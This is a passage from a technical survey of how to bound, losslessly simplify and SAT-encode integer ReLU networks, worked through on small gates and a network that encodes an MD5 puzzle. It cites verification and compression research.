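This is the true minimum. The bound improves because $x_1$ cancels in step 3, whereas interval arithmetic had already replaced $x_1$ with numbers, which prevented the cancellation. The range of $q_3$ shrinks from 0–94 to 19–94, so its ReLU is now provably always on. In the next layer, the pre-activation of $y_2$ is $q_3 - 4q_1$, which is now at least 19 − 4 = 15, so this ReLU is always on too. This leaves three of the original five ReLUs undecided and reduces the maximum number of phase combinations from 32 to 8.

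Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) say in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that one such backward pass, for one target, takes about as long as the pass that computes a gradient in training. But the lines for an undecided ReLU depend on $l$ and $u$, so the method first needs limits for every hidden layer, and running a backward pass from each of those layers gives the tightest ones. The number of layer-to-layer steps then grows with the square of the depth, reaching about 3.7 million for the 2,721 layers of Jane Street's network. Each step handles a row of coefficients for every neuron being bounded.

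To reduce computation, the Luna program of LeCates and Wu runs an interval pass first and starts a backward pass only from layers that still have undecided ReLUs. A faster variant uses the interval bounds for all hidden layers and makes a single backward pass from the output, but it gives looser bounds.

Another method, symbolic propagation, carries the expressions forwards. In one version that Szász and Bánhelyi tested, each neuron stores a linear function of the inputs. An undecided ReLU multiplies this function by $\lambda = u/(u-l)$ and adds a new variable that ranges from 0 to $\lambda|l|$, which covers the gap between the two parallel lines that bound the ReLU. On their six networks, with input intervals 0.02 wide, the output intervals had an average width of 0.41, compared with 210 for plain interval arithmetic. One network accounts for most of that 210, but the symbolic bounds were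 narrower on all six, by factors from about 8 to 3,000. On the network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, symbolic propagation took only 0.092 seconds, compared with 0.058 for interval arithmetic. A version with separate lower and upper functions but no new variables did far worse and took 11 seconds on the same network.

### Choosing the slopes

The free slope $\alpha$ matters more than it seems to. Typical versions of CROWN set it to 0 or 1 for each neuron by a simple rule. In the XOR gate, the upper limit of $a + b - 2g$ needs the lower line of $g$, because the coefficient of $g$ is negative. Replacing $g$ with $\alpha(a + b - 1)$ gives

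$$a + b - 2g \;\le\; (1 - 2\alpha)(a + b) + 2\alpha.$$

With slope 0 the right-hand side is $a + b$, which can be 2. With slope 1 it is $2 - (a + b)$, which can also be 2. With slope ½ the inputs cancel and it is always 1.

The lower limit is also exact. The upper linear bound on $g$ is $\tfrac12(a + b)$, so $a + b - 2g$ is at least 0. The outer ReLU's input is therefore never negative, whereas interval arithmetic only bounds it between −2 and 2. Since the output is again in [0, 1], the same argument applies to the next XOR, and the bounds for a tree of any height stay within [0, 1] without clamping.

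α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient descent. It computes the bound, works out how the bound would change with each slope, adjusts all the slopes a little, and repeats. Every intermediate bound is valid because any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. LeCates and Wu optimise the slopes separately for the lower and upper limits, since the best slopes for one are usually not the best for the other. Their tests use 20 steps, each of which repeats the whole CROWN analysis. The search optimises only the output limits, so it can loosen the limits of a hidden layer. Luna therefore keeps the best hidden limits found so far.

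Luna was compared with auto_LiRPA, the most widely used implementation of α-CROWN, on eleven sets of problems from the 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, a competition for network verifiers. On CPUs, with 300 seconds per problem, Luna returned bounds for 1,974 of 2,004 problems and auto_LiRPA for 1,887. Luna's bounds were tighter on five of the sets, equal on four and very slightly looser on two. Most of the unfinished problems came from image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, of which Luna finished 170 out of 200 and auto_LiRPA 100. On a GPU, both tools finished every problem, and Luna was usually two to three times as fast. Their bounds hardly differ, so Luna's advantage is mostly speed. The MD5 network is a much larger job than the image classifiers.

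If a node in an integer network can only take integer values, one can round its upper limit down and its lower limit up, which these tools don't do. For the XOR gate, any slope strictly between 0 and 1 gives an upper limit below 2, which rounds down to 1, so a rough search for the slope is good enough. This rounding requires exact arithmetic. Luna uses floating-point numbers, and LeCates and Wu state that its guarantees hold only up to rounding errors. If such a program returned 0.9999999 for a true limit of 1, rounding down would give 0 and exclude a value that the node takes. Calculating with fractions avoids this. Another option is to have a proof assistant check the result, and the Lean library of George and colleagues includes a checker for CROWN-style bounds that other programs produce.

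Optimising the slopes helps little for the equality test. The best possible slopes give bounds of −86.96 to 87.40, or −86 to 87 after rounding, which leaves 174 values instead of 225. The bounds stay loose because the three ReLUs cancel almost perfectly in the real network, and bounding each one with its own pair of lines loses that cancellation. For example, at $v = 199$ the middle ReLU is exactly 0, but its upper line is at 43.7 because it has to cover the whole range from $v = 0$ to $v = 255$.

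### Solving an optimisation problem for each node

Instead of searching for slopes, one can give the whole calculation to a linear programming solver. The program has a variable for every neuron before the target. Weighted sums become equations, and each undecided ReLU $h = \max(0, z)$ becomes three inequalities:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l).$$

The three inequalities describe a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph. The solver then minimises and maximises the target's pre-activation. This takes two linear programs per neuron, each about as large as the part of the network before it. For the XOR gate, this gives bounds of 0 and 1 without requiring a choice of slopes.

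For the equality test, the triangles give −86.96 and 87.40 again. The best slopes had already extracted everything that separate treatment of the neurons allows. There are two ways past this. One is to add a 0/1 variable $p$ for each undecided ReLU, which says whether it is on, along with the constraints

$$h \le u\,p, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1 - p).$$

If $p = 1$, these constraints force $h = z$, and if $p = 0$, they force $h = 0$. They now describe the ReLU exactly, so the solver returns the true limits, 0 and 1. However, the problem has become an integer program, whose worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of undecided ReLUs. Stopping the solver early still gives a valid limit, because it maintains a proven one throughout its search.

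The other way is to bound several ReLUs jointly. Baader and colleagues prove that such a multi-neuron relaxation is exact for every piecewise linear function of one variable, if a suitable single layer computes the function and the relaxation covers the whole layer. The equality test is such a function, so bounding its three ReLUs jointly gives the exact bounds, 0 and 1. A layer with thousands of neurons would need to be split into groups, and someone has to choose which neurons to group.

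*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the same loss in a different way, for image classifiers whose input may move anywhere within a small Euclidean ball. Standard bound propagation encloses a layer's pre-activations in a box, with one interval per neuron. The corners of a box around an $n$-dimensional ball are $\sqrt{n}$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, so the ReLU lines must hold for combinations of values that never occur. The paper's method keeps the box but also requires the pre-activations to equal $Wx + b$ for some $x$ in a region enclosing the previous layer's values. This preserves the relations between neurons that the weights create. Enforcing the requirement exactly would be far too slow, so the method uses a simpler, stricter condition that a graphics processor can handle.

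Verified accuracy is the share of test images for which the program proves that no allowed change alters a correct answer. On one network for handwritten digits, α-CROWN verified none of the images and the best earlier method verified 33%. The new method verified 90.5%, taking 4.4 seconds per image compared with 2.5 for α-CROWN. Splitting the problem into cases raised this to 96.5%, and attacks showed that no method could exceed 98.5%. On a harder colour-image network, verified accuracy rose from 13.5% to 39.5%, and to 49% with splitting. These large gains are for small Euclidean balls around an image. In a puzzle like Jane Street's, each character has its own independent range, so the input region is already a box and the factor $\sqrt{n}$ doesn't arise at the input. Neurons in later layers are still related, however, and the paper describes an extension to boxes.

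### Splitting and enumerating

Case distinctions can succeed where better lines don't. Suppose we split the range of $v$ in the equality test into 0–198, 199 and 200–255. In the first part all three ReLUs are off and $e = 0$. In the second, $e = 1$. In the third all three are on, and the linear expression is

$$(v - 200) - 2(v - 199) + (v - 198) = 0.$$

The three cases and linear bounds together give the exact set {0, 1}, and both are needed. Every ReLU in the third part is decided, but interval arithmetic on that part alone still returns −110 to 110 because it does not cancel $v$ against itself.

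The verifier that Li and colleagues describe automates this. It splits the input region, bounds each piece, discards the pieces it has settled and splits the rest again, processing tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. This works well for control systems with a handful of inputs. For a network with 55 input characters, halving each range once already produces $2^{55}$ pieces, about $3.6 \times 10^{16}$, so the splitting would have to be local, around a few nodes.

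If a node depends on only a few values, one can skip the algebra and try them all. The procedure is short:

1. Choose a small set of earlier nodes that together determine the target, and take the values each of them may still have.
2. Run the piece of network between them and the target for every combination.
3. Keep the set of results as the target's possible values.

This takes four runs for an XOR of two bits and 256 for the equality test. It keeps every reachable value, because the combinations include all those that occur in the real network. The number of runs is the product of the numbers of possible values, so two unrestricted bytes need 65,536 runs and three need nearly 17 million.

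Enumeration can also find gaps inside a range, which methods that return only a lower and an upper limit cannot. For the small network from the introduction, $y = 2h_1 + h_2$ with inputs from 0 to 3, interval bounds give [0, 9], and linear bounds tighten this to the exact range, [0, 6]. Enumerating the sixteen inputs shows that 5 never occurs, which leaves only six values. In an encoding with one Boolean variable per value, removing a value also removes its variable and every clause that contains it. Enumeration can skip gaps in the input too. For a character in Jane Street's puzzle, it needs only the 28 values that can occur.

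Whether this works depends on which nodes we start from. If we had enumerated over $h_1$ and $h_2$, each from 0 to 3, instead of over the inputs, we would have obtained all ten values from 0 to 9. Starting the subcircuit at these neurons loses the constraint that they are never both positive. This is the dependency problem again, at the boundary of the subcircuit. A larger subcircuit that reaches back to a common source avoids it, if the source has few enough values to enumerate.

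### Proven limits of interval arithmetic

A clamp can repair the interval bounds for an XOR, but not every function of real-valued inputs has a network for which interval arithmetic is exact. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove this in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. Whenever a network gives the same output for two different inputs, there is a smaller interval (or box, with several inputs) strictly between them for which interval arithmetic includes that output, whether or not the network can produce it there.

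The theorem's main consequence concerns three points on a line. If a ReLU network is negative around −2, positive around 0 and negative around 2, with the sign changing halfway between neighbouring points, its output must be zero at −1 and 1. By the theorem, whatever the network's size or shape, some interval strictly between −1 and 1 has computed bounds that include zero. Interval arithmetic therefore fails to prove that the output is positive on that interval, even though it is.

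The paper proves a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose points at 2, 4, 6 and so on are labelled with alternating signs, and an interval proof must cover a distance $\alpha \le 1$ on either side of each point. No network with one hidden layer can have such a proof for $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ or more points, which is nine points when $\alpha = ½$. Some of these networks can still classify the points correctly all the way to the boundaries, and the paper builds them by adding up bumps, each a scaled version of the equality test above.

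These theorems require exactness or a proof for many input intervals at once, including very small ones. They therefore don't rule out exact bounds for one fixed range, and they don't always apply to integer inputs. For real $v$ between 198.5 and 199.5, the true output of the well-behaved equality test ranges from 0.5 to 1, but interval arithmetic returns 0 to 1. The theorem predicts such an overestimate for some interval of this kind. For integer inputs, the computed range is exact on every interval. If the interval contains 199 and at least one other integer, the range is 0 to 1. If it lies entirely to one side of 199, one of the two inner ReLUs is at least 1 and the output is 0.

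More refined methods also have limits. Baader and colleagues show that CROWN and the triangle inequalities can give exact bounds for convex functions of one variable, where intervals cannot. But they prove that no finite ReLU network for the larger of two numbers, $\max(x, y)$, gives exact bounds on every box if each ReLU is relaxed on its own. The natural network is $y + \max(0, x - y)$. For inputs between 0 and 1, its true maximum is 1, but interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 2 and the triangle gives 3/2. If the inputs are bits, the output is an integer, so the 3/2 can be rounded down to the exact limit of 1. Rounding hardly helps for two bytes, where the true maximum is 255 but the interval limit is 510 and the triangle limit is 382 after rounding. Baader and colleagues point out that the exact range is trivial to find by evaluating the function at the box's lowest and highest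 corners, since it never decreases in either input.

Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) show in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* that for any continuous function on a bounded region, and any tolerance, some network has interval bounds within that tolerance of the function's true range on every box. Earlier work had established this for ReLU networks, and they extend it to most other activation functions. This is compatible with the negative result above, because a proof that must hold right up to a boundary, where the margin shrinks to zero, leaves no room for a tolerance. However, their construction requires a network of exponential size.

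### Why exact bounds are as hard as the original question

A program that computed exact limits quickly would make the solver unnecessary. For the network that encodes a 3-SAT formula, the exact upper limit of the output is 1 if the formula has a solution and 0 if it has none, so computing that limit determines whether the formula has a solution.

Approximating the range well is also hard, because an estimate that is off by less than ½ still distinguishes 0 from 1. Wang and colleagues prove this for networks with real inputs and outputs between 0 and 1. The problem is trivial if the permitted error is ½ or more, but for any smaller error it is NP-hard and also coNP-hard, where coNP is the class of problems in which a "no" answer has an easily checked certificate. This applies to every bounding method, since the theorem concerns the range itself, so a fast method can at most be expected to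 do well on the networks at hand.

Restricting the network's shape rescues very little. The hardness proofs survive if every hidden neuron must be a ReLU. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives a short argument for this, replacing each purely linear neuron with two ReLUs through the identity $z = \max(0, z) - \max(0, -z)$. (Interval arithmetic happens to lose nothing on this pair.)

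*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding an input that produces a given output is NP-complete even for deep networks with a single real input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons per layer. The construction encodes a truth assignment in the input's base-4 digits, with 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false, true" becomes 0.131 in base 4, or 0.453125 in decimal. The layers read the digits and check the clauses one after another. Two of the four neurons per layer serve as working memory, and another records how far the input is from a valid code. Approximating the smallest output to within a certain constant error is NP-hard at the same width. The problem is easy with one neuron per layer, and still open for two and three neurons with an arbitrary real input.

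## Removing neurons without changing what the network computes

Bounds narrow the values each neuron can take, and we can also use them to find neurons the network doesn't need. If a ReLU is always on, its neuron just computes a weighted sum, which the next layer can compute itself. Removing such a neuron before encoding doesn't change the solver's answer, provided that every output stays the same for every allowed input.

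### Four rules

In this table $a$ and $b$ are earlier values, $g$ and $h$ are neurons, and $y$ is a later neuron that uses them.

| Rule | Condition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a constant | $g$ has one value for every allowed input, here 3 | $y = \max(0, b + 2g - 4)$ | $y = \max(0, b + 2)$ |
| Pass on a sum | The ReLU of $g$ is always on | $g = \max(0, a + b + 1)$, $y = \max(0, 5 - 2g)$ | $y = \max(0, 3 - 2a - 2b)$ |
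| Contract a copy | $g$ has one input, weight 1 and bias 0, and the input is never negative | $g = \max(0, a)$, $y = \max(0, b - g)$ | $y = \max(0, b - a)$ |
| Merge duplicates | $g$ and $h$ have the same inputs, weights and bias | $g = h = \max(0, a - b)$, $y = \max(0, 3g - h)$ | $y = \max(0, 2g)$ |

The same proof covers all four cases. For every allowed input, $g$ equals another expression: a constant, a weighted sum, an earlier value or another neuron's output. Later neurons depend on $g$ only through its value, so replacing $g$ with that expression leaves the network's outputs unchanged. A constant neuron satisfies the equality by definition, and an always-off ReLU is a constant neuron with value 0. An always-on ReLU equals its weighted sum $z$ because $\max(0, z) = z$ whenever $z \ge 0$, and a copy is the special case $z = a$. Duplicates have equal pre-activations, so their outputs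 are equal.

If $g = w \cdot x + b$ is always on and $y$ has weight $v$ on $g$ and bias $c$, then removing $g$ gives $y$ additional weights $vw$ on the inputs of $g$ and changes its bias to $c + vb$. If the old weights and biases are integers, the new ones are too, because they are sums and products of the old ones.

The original and reduced networks may give different outputs for inputs outside the range used to compute the bounds. In *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020) call two networks "local equivalent" if they give the same outputs on a given set of inputs. Local equivalence is enough when the solver is restricted to that set.

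### The nine-neuron network, simplified

For lowercase letters, the linear bounds left only $p_1$, $p_2$ and $q_1$ undecided in the nine-neuron network. The rules then apply as follows:

1. The neuron $p_3$ is always 0, so we drop it, and $q_2 = \max(0, 1 - p_3)$ becomes the constant 1.
2. We add that constant to the bias of $y_1$, which turns $\max(0, q_1 + q_2 - 1)$ into $\max(0, q_1)$.
3. Now $y_1$ only copies $q_1$, so the two are the same node.
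4. The neuron $p_4$ is always on, so $q_3 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 150 - 2p_1)$.
5. The ReLUs of $q_3$ and $y_2$ are always on too, so $y_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 150 - 2p_1 - 4q_1$.

Nine neurons with 16 connections have become four neurons with 10 connections, and only three of the four still have a ReLU:

$$p_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad p_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1),$$
$$y_1 = q_1 = \max(0, 1 - p_1 - p_2), \quad y_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 150 - 2p_1 - 4q_1.$$

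For "ee" the outputs are still 1 and 48, and for "hi" they are still 0 and 59.

Step 3 was impossible before step 2 because $y_1$ still had two inputs. Applying one rule can make another applicable, so we apply the rules repeatedly until none fits. Each application deletes at least one node, so the process must end.

Recomputing the bounds between rounds also helps. In the equality test for 199, with $v$ between 200 and 255, passing on the three sums makes $v$ cancel and shows that the node is always 0, which plain interval arithmetic had not shown.

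The bounds computed before the simplification are still worth keeping. In the nine-neuron network, linear bounds showed that $q_3$ is at least 19 and $y_2$ at least 15. A plain interval pass over the simplified formula for $y_2$ gives a lower bound of only 44 − 50 − 4 = −10. Both lower bounds on $y_2$ are valid because its values haven't changed, so we can use the tighter one, 15.

### Conditions that are easy to leave out

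Jane Street's account of the MD5 puzzle states three of these rules more loosely. Alex used them to cut his program from about 2 million nodes to 75,000. His code may have checked more than the account mentions, but applying the rules as written could change what the network computes.

A neuron with a single incoming connection of weight exactly 1 does not always copy its input. If the input $a$ is a bit and the bias is −1, the neuron computes $\max(0, a - 1)$, which is always 0. Such a connection is the account's only condition for a copy, and its justification is that the network's values are integers. Integers make it easy to check that a weight is exactly 1, but they don't rule out this case.

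For duplicates, it requires "exactly the same input vector" and does not mention the bias. The last layers of the MD5 network show why the bias matters. Each equality test there uses three neurons with the same input and weight but with biases spaced 1 apart, and combines their outputs with the weights 1, −2 and 1. If we merged the three neurons, these weights would add up to 0. Every test would then fail, the network would output 0 for every input, and the solver would report that the puzzle has no solution.

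The third loose rule, that a neuron needs no ReLU if all its incoming weights are positive, is false. The AND gate $g = \max(0, a + b - 1)$ is a counterexample. Both weights are 1, but when both bits are 0, the sum is −1 and the ReLU has to raise it to 0. Without that ReLU, the XOR gate $\max(0, a + b - 2g)$ would output 2 instead of 0 for the same bits. The rule fails even when the bias is zero. For example, $\max(0, x)$ has a positive weight and no bias, but it still needs its ReLU if $x$ ranges from −3 to 3.

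Dobler and Lemmerich (2025), in *Linearity-based neural network compression*, add the rule's missing conditions. The inputs, weights and bias must all be non-negative, so that the sum has no negative term and the ReLU is always on. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, tested how well the language model GPT-6-Astra can build, repair and analyse small networks by working directly on the weights. They found that its patterns of failure included treating a non-linear network as linear.

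The corrected rule is a special case of interval bounds. The lower bound of a pre-activation is $W^+ l + W^- u + b$. If no weight is negative, the $W^-$ term is zero, and if $l$ and $b$ are also non-negative, the bound is at least zero. An interval pass therefore finds every ReLU that the rule finds, and some that it misses. The rule misses $p_4 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 150)$ because the bias is negative, but the codes of two lowercase letters add up to at least 194, so the pre-activation is always positive. The rule also misses $\max(0, 1 - a)$, the NOT of a bit $a$, because the weight is negative, but $1 - a$ is never below zero.

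The sign rule is almost useless in trained networks. Dobler and Lemmerich checked 61 classifiers with 832 hidden neurons each and found 18 neurons whose weights and bias were all positive. All 18 were in the first layer, where the inputs could be negative, so the rule applied to no neurons. This is unsurprising because each neuron in a later layer had at least 64 weights, and nothing in training pushes them all toward the same sign.

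### Fewer neurons, more connections

Dropping constants, contracting copies and merging duplicates never adds a connection, but passing an always-on neuron's sum on to later neurons can. Suppose the neuron has $m$ inputs and feeds $n$ later neurons. Removing it deletes $m + n$ weights and one bias, but each of the $n$ later neurons then needs a connection to each of the $m$ inputs, which can add as many as $mn$ weights. With three inputs and three later neurons, removal deletes seven numbers and can add nine.

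Removing several always-on neurons from the same layer is cheaper, because their new connections coincide and their weights simply add up. By Dobler and Lemmerich's formula, removing $k$ of them from a fully connected layer pays off if

$$k\,(m + n + 1) \ge mn.$$

Between two layers of 100 neurons, this takes at least 50 always-on neurons. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* describes how to fold a layer into the next when the whole layer is stable, by multiplying the two weight matrices. Folding a layer of 100 neurons between two others of 100 halves the number of weights, but folding a layer of 10 between the same two raises the number from 2,000 to 10,000.

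Even a substitution that reduces the number of connections can make the formula larger. Suppose that seven always-on neurons add eight bits in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, until one total remains. Substituting the first six neurons into the last leaves a single neuron with eight inputs and reduces the connections from 14 to 8. But if the formula has to list every combination of a neuron's input values, the single neuron needs $2^8 = 256$ entries, while the seven small ones need 59 in total. For sixteen bits the numbers are 65,536 and 199. An always-on neuron that stores an intermediate sum can be worth keeping, so one should estimate the size of the formula before each substitution.

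Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023), in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, avoid the extra connections in a different way. Their program, REDNet, replaces the always-on neurons of a layer with a smaller set of always-on neurons, one for each neuron in the next layer. In their example, two inputs between −1 and 1 feed five hidden neurons, of which one is always off, three are always on and one, $u$, is undecided. After substitution the two outputs are

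$$y_1 = x_1 - x_2 + 1 - u, \qquad y_2 = 3x_1 + x_2 + 7 + u.$$

REDNet then creates a neuron for each of the two sums. The sum $3x_1 + x_2 + 7$ is never negative, so its ReLU leaves it unchanged. The sum $x_1 - x_2 + 1$ can fall to −1, so REDNet raises its bias by 1 to keep it nonnegative and subtracts the 1 again in $y_1$. This reduces the hidden neurons from five to three without removing a layer. REDNet works backwards from the last hidden layer because the output layer is usually small and shrinking each layer makes the one before it easier to shrink.

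### Exact compression of trained networks

How much these rules remove from a trained network depends heavily on the training. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam trained classifiers for handwritten digits with two hidden layers, and let each of the 784 pixels take any value from 0 to 1. For each neuron, an integer programming solver determined whether the pre-activation could be positive and whether it could be negative. Some of the networks had $\ell_1$ regularization, a penalty in training on the absolute size of the weights. These are the averages over 31 networks per row, each with 200 hidden neurons:

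| Penalty | Accuracy | Always off, removed | Always on, kept | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.00% | 0 | 0 | 385 s |
| 0.0001 | 98.14% | 29.7 | 29.1 | 456 s |
| 0.0005 | 97.14% | 61.6 | 93.4 | 421 s |

Without the penalty, not one neuron was stable. A small penalty made 15% of the neurons removable and slightly improved the accuracy, while a larger one doubled that share at the cost of about one percentage point. All the removed neurons were always off. The method deletes an always-on neuron only if its weights are a linear combination of those of other always-on neurons in the layer, or if the whole layer is stable, and neither occurred. (In an integer network, such a combination can also introduce fractions.)

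Solving two optimisation problems per neuron is slow. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, replace them with a single search. A neuron is not stable if one input turns it on and another turns it off. Their algorithm first runs the training images through the network, which shows within seconds that many neurons are not stable. The solver then looks for an input that puts as many neurons as possible into a state they have not yet been in. Once it proves that no such input exists, every neuron that has been in only one state is stable.

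This was a median of 83 times faster than the 2020 method on digits and 183 times faster on small colour photographs. It removed about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections from sufficiently large digit classifiers trained with enough regularization to match the accuracy of unregularized ones. But the time still rose steeply with depth. Networks with two layers of 100 neurons took three to four seconds. With five such layers and one of the stronger penalties, three out of five runs hit the three-hour limit, and the rest took over an hour on average. Serra and colleagues say that the approach does not extend to very large networks.

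REDNet uses CROWN's bounds instead of an exact search, so it can miss stable neurons, but it removed far more neurons. The reduced networks had on average 10.6 times fewer ReLUs, and 95 times fewer in the best case. The verifier α,β-CROWN ran about 1.5 times as fast on them. The reduction was probably much larger because verification usually concerns small changes to one image, and few ReLUs switch within such a small region. However, each region needs its own reduced network.

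Some methods shrink the network further by giving up exactness. Serra and colleagues also tried treating a neuron as stable if it never switched between active and inactive on the training images. Only about 1% of those neurons switched on the test images. That may be acceptable for running a classifier, but a solver searches all inputs, including the rare ones on which the shortcut fails, so it could return an input that does not work on the original network. Dobler and Lemmerich's practical method has the same weakness because it can change individual outputs. They call it lossless because most of their networks kept their accuracy at a quarter of the size.

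In *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) shift biases to stabilize neurons that almost never switch, and merge neurons that are nearly always on and off together. On a problem in chemical process design, this cut solving time by 40% to 50%, with results within 1% of the reference solution. That error is acceptable for designing a chemical plant but not for finding an input with an exact hash.

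*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) provides the best evidence for formulas that go to a logic solver. They translated a digit classifier with 6-bit numbers into a formula about fixed-width binary numbers. They used interval bounds to leave out the cases of each ReLU that could never occur and to work out how many bits each variable needed. With all their techniques, the solver settled 318 of 391 questions about small changes to images. It settled 315 without the shortened bit widths, and only 88 when they kept the bounds but encoded every ReLU in full.

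## One Boolean variable for each possible value

After interval bounds have narrowed the nodes' ranges and the simplifications have removed unneeded nodes, each remaining node has a domain, which is the list of values it may still take. The direct encoding gives each node one Boolean variable for each value in its domain. For example, a node $h$ that can be 0, 1 or 2 gets the variables $[h=0]$, $[h=1]$ and $[h=2]$, where $[h=2]$ is true when $h$ equals 2. The formula also needs clauses that give each node exactly one value and clauses that reproduce each neuron's arithmetic.

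### Clauses for one node

For a node with bounds $l$ and $u$, a single clause requires at least one of the variables to be true:

$$[h=l] \lor [h=l+1] \lor \dots \lor [h=u].$$

A second group of clauses forbids every pair of values from being true together:

$$\lnot[h=i] \lor \lnot[h=j] \qquad \text{for all } l \le i < j \le u.$$

A domain of $d$ values has $d(d-1)/2$ such pairs, so five values take 1 + 10 = 11 clauses. Tamura, Tanjo and Banbara give the same count in *Sugar*, a talk about a SAT-based solver for integer problems. A byte has 256 values and takes 32,641 clauses.

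The domain may have gaps. A character in Jane Street's puzzle can take 28 values, which form only 378 pairs, compared with 7,503 for the whole interval from 0 to 122.

A node with one possible value is a constant and needs no variable. A node with two possible values needs one variable, true for one value and false for the other, and no domain clauses. *Learning to Select SAT Encodings for Pseudo-Boolean and Linear Integer Constraints* (Ulrich-Oltean, Nightingale and Walker, 2023) describes a translation program, Savile Row, that treats two-valued variables this way. In a network built from logic gates, tight bounds reduce most nodes to one Boolean variable each.

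For large domains, "at most one" can be encoded with fewer clauses. Krapivin and colleagues describe a construction by Chen that arranges the variables in a grid. For a byte, the grid has 16 rows and 16 columns, and each row and column gets a helper variable. Each value's variable implies the helpers of its row and column, which takes 512 clauses. It is then enough to require that at most one row helper and at most one column helper be true. Using the same construction for each of these two groups of 16 brings the total to 600 clauses, whereas the pairwise encoding needs 32,640, one for each pair of values. Krapivin and colleagues prove that any encoding needs at least 527 clauses for 256 variables, so little further reduction is possible.

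As the solver searches, it rules out values, and the values that remain form a smaller domain for each node. *A framework for good SAT translations* (2014) notes that the solver's partial assignments correspond one-to-one with these domains if the formula has both kinds of domain clause and unit propagation has finished. One can therefore follow the solver's progress as a list of shrinking domains.

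### A neuron as a table

The most literal way to encode a neuron $y$ with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is to list every combination of input values. If the inputs $v_1, \dots, v_n$ give the output $w$, the clause is

$$\lnot[x_1=v_1] \lor \dots \lor \lnot[x_n=v_n] \lor [y=w],$$

which amounts to "if the inputs have these values, the output is $w$".

For the AND gate $g = \max(0, a+b-1)$ with 0–1 inputs, each node is a single variable and the table has four rows:

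| $a$ | $b$ | $a+b-1$ | $g$ | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | $a \lor b \lor \lnot g$ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $a \lor \lnot b \lor \lnot g$ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $\lnot a \lor b \lor \lnot g$ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $\lnot a \lor \lnot b \lor g$ |

The first two clauses differ only in the sign of $b$, so together they require $a \lor \lnot g$ whatever $b$ is. In the same way, the first and third require $b \lor \lnot g$. These two shorter clauses imply the first three rows, which leaves

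$$\lnot g \lor a, \qquad \lnot g \lor b, \qquad \lnot a \lor \lnot b \lor g.$$

These are the usual three clauses for an AND gate, and they allow more unit propagation than the clauses from the table. Suppose the solver sets $g$ to true. The first three rows of the table shrink to $a \lor b$, $a \lor \lnot b$ and $\lnot a \lor b$, each with two undetermined literals, so unit propagation stops. With the short clauses, unit propagation sets both $a$ and $b$ to true.

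*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) encodes networks of logic gates this way, one gate at a time. Tables also work for slightly larger pieces. In *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables*, Benamira, Guérand and colleagues (2023) build networks from blocks with at most nine binary inputs and one binary output, so that they can run each block on all of its possible inputs, at most 512. The weights inside a block can be arbitrary real numbers, because the encoding uses only the block's table. In their worked example, a two-layer block with four inputs has a table of 16 rows, and the output is 1 in just one of them. Five clauses can replace the 16 clauses for the individual rows: four that each require one input to have its value from that row whenever the output is 1, and one that requires the output to be 1 whenever all four inputs have those values.

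They shrink some tables further by using input combinations that cannot occur. For example, one block takes as inputs the answers to "born in the US" and "born in the UK", which are never both yes. The output in those rows doesn't matter, so a minimisation program may choose it freely. Similarly, a row of a neuron's table can be omitted from a SAT formula if the rest of the formula already excludes that combination of inputs.

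When the output has more than two values, the table relies on the at-most-one clauses. A row with output 2 requires $[y=2]$ to be true but does not forbid $[y=5]$, so without those clauses, a solver searching for an input that produces 5 could return one that produces 2. Alternatively, conflict clauses can replace each row, with each clause ruling out the row's combination of inputs together with one wrong output. If the output has $d$ values, each row becomes $d-1$ conflict clauses. The sum of eight bits, which ranges from 0 to 8, therefore needs 2,048 clauses instead of 256. With conflict clauses, the at-most-one clauses are optional, because if several values of a node are true at once, any of them belongs to a solution.

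### Running sums

The size of a table is the product of its inputs' domain sizes, so tables are hopeless for neurons with many inputs. The usual remedy is to add the inputs one at a time. For a neuron with eight inputs of weight 1, let

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_k = s_{k-1} + x_k \quad (k = 2, \dots, 8).$$

Each $s_k$ becomes a node with its own interval bound, obtained by adding up the bounds of the inputs so far. Each addition has a small table of its own, with one clause for each pair of values:

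$$\lnot[s_{k-1}=i] \lor \lnot[x_k=j] \lor [s_k=i+j].$$

If the inputs are 0 or 1, $s_{k-1}$ has $k$ possible values and the step to $s_k$ takes $2k$ clauses. The seven steps take 4 + 6 + ... + 16 = 70. The total $s_8$ lies between 0 and 8, and nine more clauses map it to the output by adding the bias and applying the ReLU. For inputs between 0 and 255, the same counts are very different:

| | Inputs 0–1 | Inputs 0–255 |
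|---|---|---|
| One table: clauses | 256 | $2^{64} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Running sums: clauses for the additions | 70 | 1,829,632 |
| Running sums: clauses from total to output | 9 | 2,041 |
| Running sums: new variables for $s_2$ to $s_8$ | 42 | 8,932 |
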